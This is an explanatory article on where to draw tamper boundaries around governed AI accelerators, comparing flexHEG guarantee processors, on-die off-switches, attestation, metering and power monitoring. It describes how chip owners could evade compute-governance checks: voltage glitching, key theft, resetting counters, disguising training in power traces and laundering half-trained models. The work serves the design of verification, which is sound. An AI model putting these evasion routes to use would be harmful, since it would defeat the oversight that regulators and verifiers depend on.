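# Where to put the tamper boundary around governed AI compute: package, board, server, rack or hall

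## What is a tamper boundary, and why does governed AI compute need one?

A tamper boundary is a physical perimeter around hardware, inside which nobody should be able to open, probe or modify anything without detection. Engineers have built these boundaries for decades around cryptographic coprocessors, the small computers that guard encryption keys. More recently, researchers have proposed them for accelerators, the specialised AI chips that fill data centers. Accelerators are much larger and hotter than cryptographic coprocessors.

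Proposals in the field of compute governance would set rules for AI through the chips it runs on. A government or a group of states could do this because training an advanced AI model takes many accelerators, which come from a very concentrated supply chain. A rule might cap the computation that goes into one model, or restrict where a finished model may run. The Prover operates the chips and claims to comply, and the Verifier checks that claim. If part of the checking happens in the hardware, the Verifier can trust it only if the Prover cannot alter that hardware unnoticed. A designer can try to prevent undetected tampering at five scales: the accelerator package, the circuit board, the server, the rack or the whole data hall. The literature on which scale to choose consists mostly of design arguments and estimates, with few experiments.

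### The owner as adversary

In most computer security, the owner wants the defences to work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect valuable AI models, calls for shielded racks and for entrance vestibules that stop one person slipping in behind another. An operator who fears theft will want these protections to work. Under a governance scheme, the same operator may have a reason to want them to fail, and also controls access to the vestibule. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines an "adversary" as anyone who tries to get round the governance mechanism, which could be an ordinary company evading a regulation.

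An adversary who owns the hardware controls its electricity, cooling and network connection, can move a unit to a laboratory, has no deadline, and can sacrifice several units while learning how to open one. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish covert adversaries from overt ones. A covert adversary cheats only where detection seems unlikely, so it has to limit how many people know and how many machines it alters. Their example from business is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees took part. A state secretly cheating on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists. An overt adversary, such as a state that has openly broken its commitments, no longer cares who notices. It might assign thousands of specialists, who could turn one successful attack into a routine procedure for a whole fleet of accelerators.

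Commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, according to CNAS. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, makes the same point about the protection on Nvidia's Hopper generation of accelerators. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven showed that an attacker with physical access to a server's motherboard could bypass the hardware protection of cloud servers without leaving a trace.

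Periodically examining the chips would not solve the problem. A leading accelerator has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and the Oxford report finds no known way to image them without destroying the chip. Nor can anybody prove that two chips are identical, so destroying a sample and finding it clean does not show that the rest are clean. Sampling still helps where a cheat would have to alter a large share of the chips, but it is of little use where one altered chip is enough. A Verifier therefore has to establish that a chip was sound at some point, and then rely on the tamper boundary to establish that nobody has reached inside it since.

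### From the die to the hall

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which Petrie and Aarne describe as background to their designs, shows what each possible boundary would take in.

The compute die, at the centre, is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The package is the sealed component that contains the die and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the die that hold a model's weights and intermediate results during a computation. A boundary at the package therefore encloses both the calculation and the data in use. The package is small enough to hold in one hand and may give off 1,200 watts of heat.

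The board holds the packages and the power regulators, clocks and connectors they need to run. It also holds the storage for firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages each device. A GB200 board carries two Blackwell packages and a Grace CPU, the general-purpose host processor that manages the accelerators' work. In many other machines the host CPU is elsewhere in the server, so "board-level protection" can cover different parts in different products.

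Two of these boards make up a server, which in this design is a tray that slides into the rack. The tray holds four accelerators, two CPUs, four network cards, slots for eight drives and a baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a separate small computer that turns the server on and off, monitors it and updates it over its own management network. An engineer who wants to protect only the AI chips can easily forget the BMC.

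The rack holds 72 accelerators in eighteen trays of four, along with nine NVLink switches in their own trays and the plumbing for liquid cooling. The switches are part of the scale-up network, the fastest links in the system, which join all 72 accelerators into what is in effect one machine. Any boundary smaller than the rack cuts across those links. The design can also occupy two racks, in which case even a rack-sized boundary would cut across them.

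In the hall, racks connect through the scale-out network, which uses slower Ethernet or InfiniBand links over optical cable. Another network connects to stored data and the internet. A boundary around the hall also encloses power distribution, pumps and, unlike the smaller boundaries, people with a legitimate reason to be inside. Protecting a hall resembles guarding a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates, and cameras pointed at the chips to catch anyone removing, adding or modifying them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) combines cameras with on-site inspectors and measurements of power and network traffic. A boundary can also be drawn at a cluster's network connections instead of the hall's walls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures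 the traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checking.

Every wire, fibre, pipe or opening that passes through a boundary is a crossing. Moving the boundary outward encloses some crossings and creates others. The connection between die and memory stays inside the package, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates it very difficult to tap, even for a Verifier who has permission. Network cards and switches are much easier for both the Verifier and an attacker to reach.

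### The flexHEG proposal

Much of the argument about where to put the tamper boundary goes back to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a concept from David "davidad" Dalrymple, then at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the on-device check, "including by highly sophisticated physical tampering", without permanently disabling the device. The memo listed four layers: a secure processor to check whether a computation complies, inputs that carry information about the accelerator's activity to that processor, tamper detection with a means of disabling the chip, and a power source that keeps the protection running when the device is unplugged.

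*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, turned this into an engineering outline. A parallel effort aimed to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, as a starting point that would not meet the full security requirements. ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, the second part, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the technical options, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses treaties.

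The 2025 series calls the secure processor a guarantee processor. This small, auditable processor observes an accelerator's use and checks agreed rules, or enforces them if its owner or a regulator has configured it to. The secure enclosure is the tamper-protected physical casing around the governed hardware. In the basic layout, each accelerator shares an enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the rest of the world. Petrie and Aarne keep the processor and enclosure separate to simplify the design and to let different parties make each one when neither would trust the other to make both.

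An alternative to a single protected box is to scatter thousands of small enforcement blocks across the accelerator die. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this design with the guarantee processor; 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to deal with many blocks, but each one is exposed on the chip's surface. The single guarantee processor is easier to harden, but it is a single point of failure.

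Between 2024 and 2025 the proposal came to rely less on hardware alone. Dalrymple originally envisioned a flawless device that would enforce the rules by itself, and the 2024 memo listed freedom from chip registries and human inspections among the benefits. By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues thought this infeasible for early versions. The hardware had no track record to justify that much trust, so occasional inspections were probably a practical necessity, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. Once inspectors visit, a casing that only records a break-in becomes useful, as does a boundary big enough to walk around. The interim report had mentioned data center security only in a footnote, as an extreme case outside its scope, while the 2025 series lists enclosures for a chip, a board, several accelerators in a tray, a rack, and larger configurations.

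### Keys, signed statements and what they assume

An enclosure keeps people out, but a distant Verifier also needs evidence of what is happening inside. That evidence starts with a root of trust, the hardware-held key and code on which all later security checks depend. The hardware uses it to produce an attestation, a signed statement of the hardware's identity and the software it runs. *BOLT* (2025), a paper on secure accelerators, describes the usual procedure. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the device, or the device derives one from its root of trust. The Verifier sends a new challenge each time, and the device signs a report containing that challenge, the device's unique identifier and a measurement of its current state, such as a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its loaded firmware. Because the report must include the new challenge, the Prover cannot replay an old one.

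The procedure depends on the assumption, stated in *BOLT*, that no attacker can forge the key. That assumption is in dispute for governed compute because the Prover owns the device that holds the key. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any report from any machine.

Confidential computing runs a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it, and uses attestation to prove this. The protected area need not match any physical casing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the H100's protected area as the accelerator and a trusted host CPU, with the link between them encrypted but the HBM and the NVLink traffic between accelerators unencrypted. According to the paper, the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, though the overhead was hard to test. Encryption lets a designer leave a cable outside the tamper boundary, but it does not protect the component at the end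 of the cable that holds the key.

### Three things to protect

Designers have three different aims for a tamper boundary, and a boundary can serve one of them well and another hardly at all. Proposals often describe hardware as "tamper-proof" as if one quality served all three.

Keeping keys and data secret leaves the least room for failure. Opening a single device may be enough to leak a model's weights, and discovering the breach at the next inspection would be too late. This calls for tamper-responsive protection, which detects interference and reacts at once, in this case by erasing every secret before the attacker reaches it. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation and nobody trusts a compromised device again.

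Wiping an accelerator's secrets may not be enough to keep the rules in force, because the chip can still do arithmetic and an owner who has openly abandoned an agreement may not care about the keys. The tamper response has to disable the accelerator permanently, for example by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses on the chip, before the attacker can switch off the guarantee processor. However, a state might have to modify thousands or millions of accelerators to escape a licensing rule, so the cost per device, which is unknown, matters more than whether a break-in is possible at all. In August 2024 the interim report called it unclear whether state attackers could defeat the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that state attackers likely can, and that the cost for each further device is difficult to estimate.

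Proving afterwards what happened is easier to arrange. Tamper-evident protection, which ensures that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, is enough if tampering with a large number of devices could not go undetected. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and it can use the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material. It does need inspectors and an owner who lets them in. It also depends on the first aim, since a stolen signing key would let the Prover forge the record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, tries to reduce that dependence. The Prover hands over signed hashes of its records and keeps the originals. Later the Verifier picks a random subset, and the Prover must submit those originals to a secure evaluation environment. Repeated computation and cross-checks provide much of the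 assurance that would otherwise have to come from an enclosure.

### The trade-off in size

A larger boundary is attractive for any of these aims because it contains more of the relevant components. A rack-sized boundary can include the host CPU, the firmware storage on the board and the switches, all of which a package-sized one leaves out. It is probably also quicker to build, since Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to need less tailoring to a particular accelerator and to fit standard tray or rack dimensions.

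The same paper also gives the case against larger enclosures. The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the likelier it is that one will fail and need a technician, and ideally nobody would ever reopen the enclosure. A larger surface has more room for flaws, and a single breach gives the attacker access to every accelerator inside. Tampering is also harder to sense, because a fine conductive mesh can wrap a small box completely, whereas a hall has doors, pipes and staff moving around. A designer choosing between package, board, server, rack and hall has to judge how much each step outward gains and how much of that gain is lost to the extra openings.

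## Which components must an attacker reach to bypass the rules?

A tamper boundary only has to contain the components that could help an attacker break the rule, and these differ between rules. To find the smallest sufficient boundary, a designer can write down the exact claim to protect, such as "this accelerator does no work without a valid licence", and then list every component that could make the claim false by misbehaving. The designer then has to put each component inside the boundary, check its output cryptographically so that interference is detectable, or show that its misbehaviour is harmless. The smallest boundary that holds all the components assigned to the inside is enough.

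Nvidia's confidential computing can be read as an application of this method. Nvidia publishes few details, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the system from patents, open-source driver code and messages intercepted on an H100 server. The claim is that the machine's operator cannot read or alter a customer's workload. Nvidia assumes that the operator may control the BMC, try to replace the accelerator's firmware, and tamper with PCIe, the general-purpose link between the CPU and the accelerator. The design therefore encrypts data sent over the link and checks the firmware's signature. Shutting the machine down doesn't break the claim, so the design can ignore it. The customer still has to trust the host CPU, which runs the protected virtual machine, and a few small security processors on the accelerator's die, one of which has sole access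 to the chip's fused identity key.

Nvidia's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package to probe the HBM, because this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. If the adversary is a state that owns the chips, a tamper boundary has to protect against this attack.

### Five functions, five lists

**Usage licences.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The meter, the throttle and the key that checks the regulator's signature can all be on the die. The host CPU delivers the licence but cannot forge it, and withholding it only stops the chip. The chip must also record which licences it has used, which it can do by burning one fuse for each.

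The clock matters only for some licences. If the meter counts clock cycles, an owner who slows the clock also slows the work, but a licence that expires on a certain date needs a clock the owner cannot set. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests licences for specific model weights as a later extension. These would add the HBM to the list because the chip would need to identify which weights it had loaded.

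**Compute metering.** To support the claim "this accelerator performed at most N operations this month", the meter and the signing key have to be inside the boundary. The host can block a report, but the Verifier can count a missing report as a month of full use. Keeping the count when the power goes off is harder. Flash memory wears out if the chip saves every change, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at regular intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor to power one last save when the power fails. If the flash is outside the package, the owner might restore an older, lower count. The boundary would then have to include the board, unless the designer can fit the storage in the package.

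**Workload attestation.** The Prover claims to have run particular software on particular data. The host CPU prepares both before the accelerator receives them, and Gu and colleagues note that anyone who compromises the virtual machine on the CPU also undermines the accelerator's protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check that combines signed statements from the CPU and the accelerator. The accelerator releases its session keys only after the whole chain of signatures is found valid. The tamper boundary must therefore include the host CPU, which means enclosing the board on a GB200 but the server in many other machines. KU Leuven's bypass needed access only to the motherboard, which suggests that protecting the CPU chip alone would not be enough.

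**Limits on cluster size.** O'Gara and colleagues describe a fixed set of chips that can communicate at high speed only with each other, and an adjustable cap under which each chip checks its partners' identities. If every accelerator encrypts all outgoing data and is given keys only for approved partners, the network cards and switches can stay outside the tamper boundary. The encryption must also cover PCIe, because data can reach other accelerators through the host CPU, though more slowly. Without encryption, the boundary has to enclose the links, which in an NVL72 means enclosing the rack.

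Cluster limits are also unusually vulnerable to a few breaches. An owner must alter every chip to escape a licensing rule, but may need to compromise only a few devices to join two supposedly separate clusters. Those devices can then pass averaged gradients (the updates from which a model learns) between the clusters. A high cost per breach is therefore a much weaker deterrent for cluster limits than for licensing rules.

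**Proof of location** relies on servers at known places, called landmarks, which send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Anything between the chip and the landmark can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away. O'Gara and colleagues consider this tolerable because a regulator can treat the chip as being in a forbidden country unless the replies rule that out. Only the signing key has to be inside the tamper boundary.

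Unusually fast replies are more of a concern. A private fibre link can be faster than ordinary internet routes, so a Verifier who converts time into distance using typical internet speeds may underestimate how far away the chip is. Using the physical maximum speed instead would avoid this error but give a less precise location. Satellite-based methods may be more precise, but they may need a secure clock near the chip, which would add to the list of components.

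The table below combines the five lists. "Checked" means a component can stay outside the boundary because signatures or encryption expose interference, and "harmless" means it can stay there without any check. The entries are inferences from published designs, not test results.

| Component | Usage licence | Metering of one chip | Workload attestation | Cluster-size limit | Proof of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
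| Die | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| HBM | Harmless | Harmless | Inside | Harmless | Harmless |
| Firmware storage | Checked | Checked; inside if it keeps the count | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Clock | Harmless; inside if licences expire by date | Harmless if the Verifier times reports | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless if landmarks do the timing |
| Power regulator | Inside or sensed | Inside or sensed | Inside or sensed | Inside or sensed | Inside or sensed |
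| Host CPU | Harmless | Harmless | Inside | Checked | Harmless |
| BMC | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Network card | Harmless | Harmless | Checked | Checked | Harmless |
| Switch | Harmless | Harmless | Checked | Checked; inside if links are unencrypted | Harmless |
| **Smallest boundary** | Package | Package, or board if the count is stored there | Board if it holds the host CPU, otherwise server | Package with encrypted links, rack without | Package |

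The power regulator could change several of these answers. Petrie and Aarne warn that on an unprotected chip, disturbing the supply voltage can make a signature check pass when it should fail. All five functions rely on such checks or on secret keys. The regulator can stay outside the tamper boundary only if the chip detects abnormal voltage and responds safely. Otherwise, every "package" in the bottom row becomes at least "board".

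### Which measurements can an outsider falsify?

A guarantee processor also needs trustworthy information about what the accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne list five possible sources: memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power. How far the owner can falsify each one depends on the boundary and on where it is measured.

Memory is the most direct source because it holds the model. If the guarantee processor reads the HBM from within the package, even a package-sized boundary protects the reading. A retrofitted device in a PCIe slot could also read the HBM, but the data would pass through other components, which a sophisticated attacker might use to supply false contents. The boundary would therefore need to enclose the whole path, which usually means the server. Nvidia's current confidential computing also blocks third-party devices from reading memory this way,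 so Nvidia might have to change it.

The host CPU sends instructions to the accelerator as kernels, the small programs that accelerators run. A monitor at the package observes the kernels that actually arrive, regardless of what the host's records contain. A monitor farther away is reliable only if nothing between it and the die has been tampered with. A record of the kernels is useful only if the accelerator executes them faithfully, so Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to recompute random samples of the results. They suggest giving it roughly as much computing power as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the repeated computing units) on a Blackwell chip.

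Network traffic shows how accelerators work together, which can't be seen from any single chip. If the boundary is at the package, board or server, the owner can send in data with a false origin unless the protected device at the other end has authenticated it. A boundary around the rack also protects the NVLink traffic, but traffic from other racks can still be faked. A boundary around the hall also protects the links between racks, leaving only the hall's outside connections exposed.

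A larger boundary does little to protect the performance counters on the die, because users can reset them through software. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Engineers built these counters for debugging, and an owner can reset them from outside any of the five boundaries without opening anything. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that users cannot reset, which would require a change to the chip or its firmware.

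The Verifier can measure power with separate equipment, so the owner would have to tamper with the meter or add an unmetered supply to falsify the reading. A sensor on the board is exposed if the boundary stops at the package. A meter on the rack's supply is protected only if the boundary includes the meter and every cable after it. Even an accurate reading may be weak evidence of how much computation took place.

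Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) works out how little a power meter reveals about hidden work. It models power as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is overhead such as idle power. The meter measures only P. The owner can lower r by changing the number format, voltage or input values, and use the saved energy for hidden work.

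The paper defines β as the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the power trace, divided by what the machine could do at full capacity in the declared format. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. On Nvidia A100s, β was at most 1.16, a bound that assumes every unknown favours the cheater at once. With a schedule designed to match the expected energy, a cheater could still reach a β of at least 0.41. When the Verifier could impose further restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the bound fell to 0.059.

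Power measurements seem better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and trained a detector only on permitted work, which was inference (running a finished model) and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. The experiment assumed that the operator could not touch the probe and depended on an honest recording of the permitted work. When 18 of the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold contained training, the detector missed all of one kind of hidden training, and it raised no alarms on declared work that might have revealed the problem. The reference recording therefore belongs on the component list, although it is not part of the server.

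At the scale of the hall, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power data to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. These findings support using a hall-level meter to check for undeclared training, but not to count operations against a cap.

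### Verifying is not enforcing

The quickest way to check workloads is to run the checking software on the host CPU. Petrie and Aarne describe work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that would create a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys in the CPU and accelerator sign a session key and a record of the software present at the start. The session key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can confirm that the recorded software ran on that machine.

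The signatures make records difficult to fake, but they do not force the owner to produce any. The owner can restart the machine with ordinary software, train any model, and then restart it with the checking software. The checker cannot prevent this because it is not running during the training. The Verifier may notice a gap in the records, but only if it knows that the machine exists and expects records covering all of the machine's time.

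Enforcement needs a component that the owner cannot bypass by choosing different software. This could be a licence check on the die or a guarantee processor that all data must pass through. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) similarly classes checks on workloads and chip location as verification, but puts the enforcement of usage restrictions under security, next to anti-tamper hardware.

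Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two without new hardware. Modified firmware would require regular authorisation for the accelerator to keep working, and the regulator would grant it only after receiving satisfactory records from the checking software. An owner who ran something else could continue only until the current authorisation expired. This arrangement needs the components for both functions, including the host CPU, which a licence alone would not require. It also needs the accelerator manufacturer's help, because the chip accepts only signed firmware.

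### A worked example: capping a training run

Suppose an agreement forbids training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that a US executive order temporarily used for reporting. Counting each chip's operations would not be enough to enforce it, because a developer could claim that 80% of a data center was serving users while the whole facility trained one model, or could present the stages of one long run as unrelated runs. The safeguards must therefore protect the claim that no model leaving the cluster depends on more than 10²⁶ operations.

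Petrie and Aarne sketch a design for this that uses an Interlock, a guarantee processor on the main data path. It assumes that each Interlock can count the operations of its own accelerator. The count then travels with the data:

1. Each accelerator is off long enough to lose everything in its memory before the run starts.
2. Its Interlock creates a new session identifier with a count of zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the Interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and that session's count.
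4. The receiving Interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions it already has, it keeps the higher count.

The number of operations behind a piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log, which has a separate entry for each accelerator to prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's operations, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, while a full record of the kernels run on 100,000 accelerators would grow by about a gigabyte per second.

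The cap must also cover data from outside the cluster. Otherwise the owner could stop just below the limit, export the half-trained model, and bring it back as "training data" with its operation count reset to zero. The Interlock therefore records a hash of all incoming data. An auditor can certify that the data is genuine, or the system can accept only data whose hash an auditor saw some months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

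The component method shows what this design relies on:

- **Die and Interlock.** Both have to be inside, along with the connection between them. Petrie and Aarne suggest performance counters, kernel scans or power readings as sources for the local count. Current counters are resettable and power gives only a loose limit, so this part probably needs a secure meter.
- **HBM and power control.** An owner who could reset the Interlock without clearing the HBM would start a new count with the old model still in memory. The power-off step has to be inside the boundary, or the Interlock has to erase the memory itself.
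- **Host CPU and BMC.** Both can stay outside if the Interlock treats everything from them as outside data and accepts only authorised updates.
- **Switches.** A switch that only forwards encrypted data can stay outside. Some switches also combine data from several accelerators on the way, and these need their own guarantee processors so that the logs stay correct.
- **Clock.** It can stay outside if the auditor certifies the age of the data.
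- **The auditor's signing key.** Anyone who steals it can certify a half-trained model as ordinary data. No boundary in the data center protects it.

How large the boundary has to be depends on where the Interlock is placed. If the Interlock covers every link out of the package, a boundary around the two may be enough, but on an H100 the Interlock would have to handle 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink traffic. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for a retrofit, and the PCIe route to the wider network carries only 128 gigabytes per second. In an NVL72, however, the NVLink traffic among the 72 accelerators doesn't pass through the network cards. The cards would have to treat the rack as one unit with a shared count, and the boundary would have to enclose the whole rack.

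The same Interlock can verify by attaching a signed log to the finished model for the Verifier to inspect, or enforce by stopping the flow of data when the total reaches 10²⁶. Both uses depend on every Interlock passing on its log accurately. One compromised Interlock could receive a nearly finished model, discard the log and send the model on with a count close to zero. The Verifier might still catch this by comparing the logs of declared models with the total operations that each chip reports, since the missing work would appear in the chip totals but in no model's log.

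## Is it enough to protect the accelerator package?

In principle, a boundary around the accelerator package looks sufficient for several rules. Usage licences, single-chip metering and proof of location depend almost entirely on parts inside the package, provided that the chip can detect a disturbed power supply. The protection also moves with the chip, which matters if theft or smuggling is a concern. Whether the package is enough in practice depends on how hard it is to get inside and whether the Verifier can trust whoever sealed it.

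### Compute and memory side by side

In an ordinary computer, the memory chips are on the circuit board, and data travels to the processor along copper traces that anyone with access to the board can reach. Leading accelerators instead use a 2.5D package, in which the compute dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring. Memory traffic crosses the interposer and never reaches the board, which *BOLT* treats as physical protection.

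Engineers chose this layout for speed and efficiency, and its security is a by-product. The workshop slides *Advancing Energy Efficient AI* put the energy to move one bit at about 12 picojoules for memory on the board, 3.5 in a 2.5D package, and 0.2 for memory bonded directly onto the compute die. If manufacturers pursue those savings, memory connections will become even harder to reach.

The package is therefore the smallest boundary that holds both the computation and its working memory. A designer could put the boundary around the compute die alone, but would then have to encrypt all traffic to and from the HBM. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, and that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes some 75 operations. This would use about 11% of the chip's computing power, unless dedicated hardware did the work more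 efficiently.

Altering circuits inside the package requires laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which edits microscopic circuits with a stream of charged atoms. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the most common of these machines can't resolve the features on chips made with processes below 7 nanometres. This probably puts this kind of tampering beyond most companies. A state can buy better equipment, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a larger enclosure around the chip's own to keep such tools away from the chip's surface.

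Information can leak without anyone opening the hardware. *BOLT* cites work showing that isolated HBM can still leak information indirectly through the host CPU, because today's accelerators rely on the host to manage their memory and schedule their work.

### Thousands of off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie works out the design that scatters small security blocks across the die. The blocks stop the chip by default, since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Each block works like this:

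1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will almost certainly never produce again. The chip exports the nonce, probably through its owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit, then adds a set amount to its allowance.
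5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

Each block's share of the chip's work can be very simple. One block might add numbers, while another sends data left or right according to the first digit of its address. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results are useless, so an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the working logic packed around them. If each alteration has a 99.9% chance of leaving the circuit intact and the attacker has to make 5,000 of them, fewer than 1% of the chips would survive.

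The calculation assumes that the attacker has to beat each block separately, but some failures would affect all of them at once. If data can take a route through the chip that no block controls, the attacker doesn't need to beat any of them, so an auditor has to check the whole layout. Someone who stole the authoriser's private key could license every chip. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. But nobody can change a hardwired key after manufacture, so any chip that accepts a stolen key will keep accepting it.

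Petrie would also mix several kinds of block, so that one mathematical or engineering flaw does not unlock the whole chip. Some would use signatures that resist quantum computers, and some would use no cryptography at all. A block without cryptography holds 10,000 secret bits, which the authoriser also knows, and each licence must contain the 50 bits selected by the nonce. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret. To forge a licence, they would then have to guess about 25 bits, which would take around a year at one guess per second.

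The main version of the block holds no secret, so an attacker has nothing to extract. Without a secret, though, the block cannot prove which chip it belongs to. An authoriser can limit how much hardware is running by issuing a fixed number of licences, but would need blocks with secret keys, or some other evidence, to know which units are running.

Honest owners face drawbacks too. A faulty block could stop legitimate work. Each round of licensing also sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry the operator of a data center deliberately isolated from outside networks.

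### A checker beneath the memory

An off-switch can stop a chip, but a licensed chip can train anything. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025), a workshop proposal, addresses the workload instead. He would put an open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small separate die, beneath the HBM stacks, where it can observe the traffic between memory and the compute die. Combined with an auditing procedure that Petrie and Aarne credit to Yonadav Shavit, it could work as follows:

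1. The compute die reads and writes model weights, data and instructions, and the chiplet observes them in transit.
2. At random moments the chiplet takes a snapshot of the memory and stores its hash.
3. The chiplet also repeats a random selection of the computations and checks the results against what the compute die wrote.
4. It signs an attestation of what it found.
5. At an audit, the developer hands over full snapshots that match the hashes, together with the code and data that explain how the memory got from one snapshot to the next.

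Petrie wants the guarantee to hold even if nobody can trust the main compute die. Leading accelerators share the HBM standard, so one chiplet design might work in several manufacturers' products. He also expects the chiplet's position beneath the HBM stack to make tampering difficult, based on geometry rather than testing.

Current HBM has little or no programmable logic. Petrie and Aarne report that Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some for commercial reasons, since processing data inside the memory avoids moving it. *Advancing Energy Efficient AI* puts the saving in access energy at more than 85%. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe custom base dies arriving with HBM4. The base die is the bottom layer of an HBM stack, roughly where a guarantee chiplet would go.

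The memory encryption in Nvidia's Blackwell generation could make the chiplet ineffective. If the compute die encrypts data before it reaches the stack, the chiplet can read only encrypted data, so Nvidia would have to share the key or change the arrangement. The chiplet also cannot detect work that stays in the compute die's small caches, or data that passes through the die without entering HBM. Space is also tight, because anything placed close to the compute die and its memory can slow the connection between them.

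### What the package leaves outside

The owner controls the electricity that enters the package. Cutting the power does little harm to the off-switch, since the allowance falls to zero and the owner loses the licence. Voltage disturbances that disrupt signature checks are more worrying, but thousands of blocks checking at random times are unlikely to fail together. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds detectors that wipe the allowance when the voltage is abnormal.

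Some of the alternative blocks are more exposed because they count used licences by setting antifuses, microscopic connections that can close only once. Setting an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, so an owner who could disable the voltage source might stop the count. The main blocks count operations, so they don't need a trustworthy clock.

NVLink and PCIe connections leave the package too, and encrypting them does little unless the package can verify what is at the other end. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed scheme, each guarantee processor receives a list of the devices it will send data to, looks up each device's public key, and uses that key to deliver a temporary session key. The lookup table comes from outside, normally from the accelerator's manufacturer. Anyone who could add a false entry could pass off an unprotected computer as a governed accelerator. Petrie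 and Aarne therefore suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare the tables.

Even a correct table cannot show that someone has broken into a listed device, so an intact package can still send a model to the wrong machine. To save work, each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients. One compromised recipient could therefore read everything the sender transmits under that key and forge messages in its name, although occasional signatures with the sender's private key would make forgery harder.

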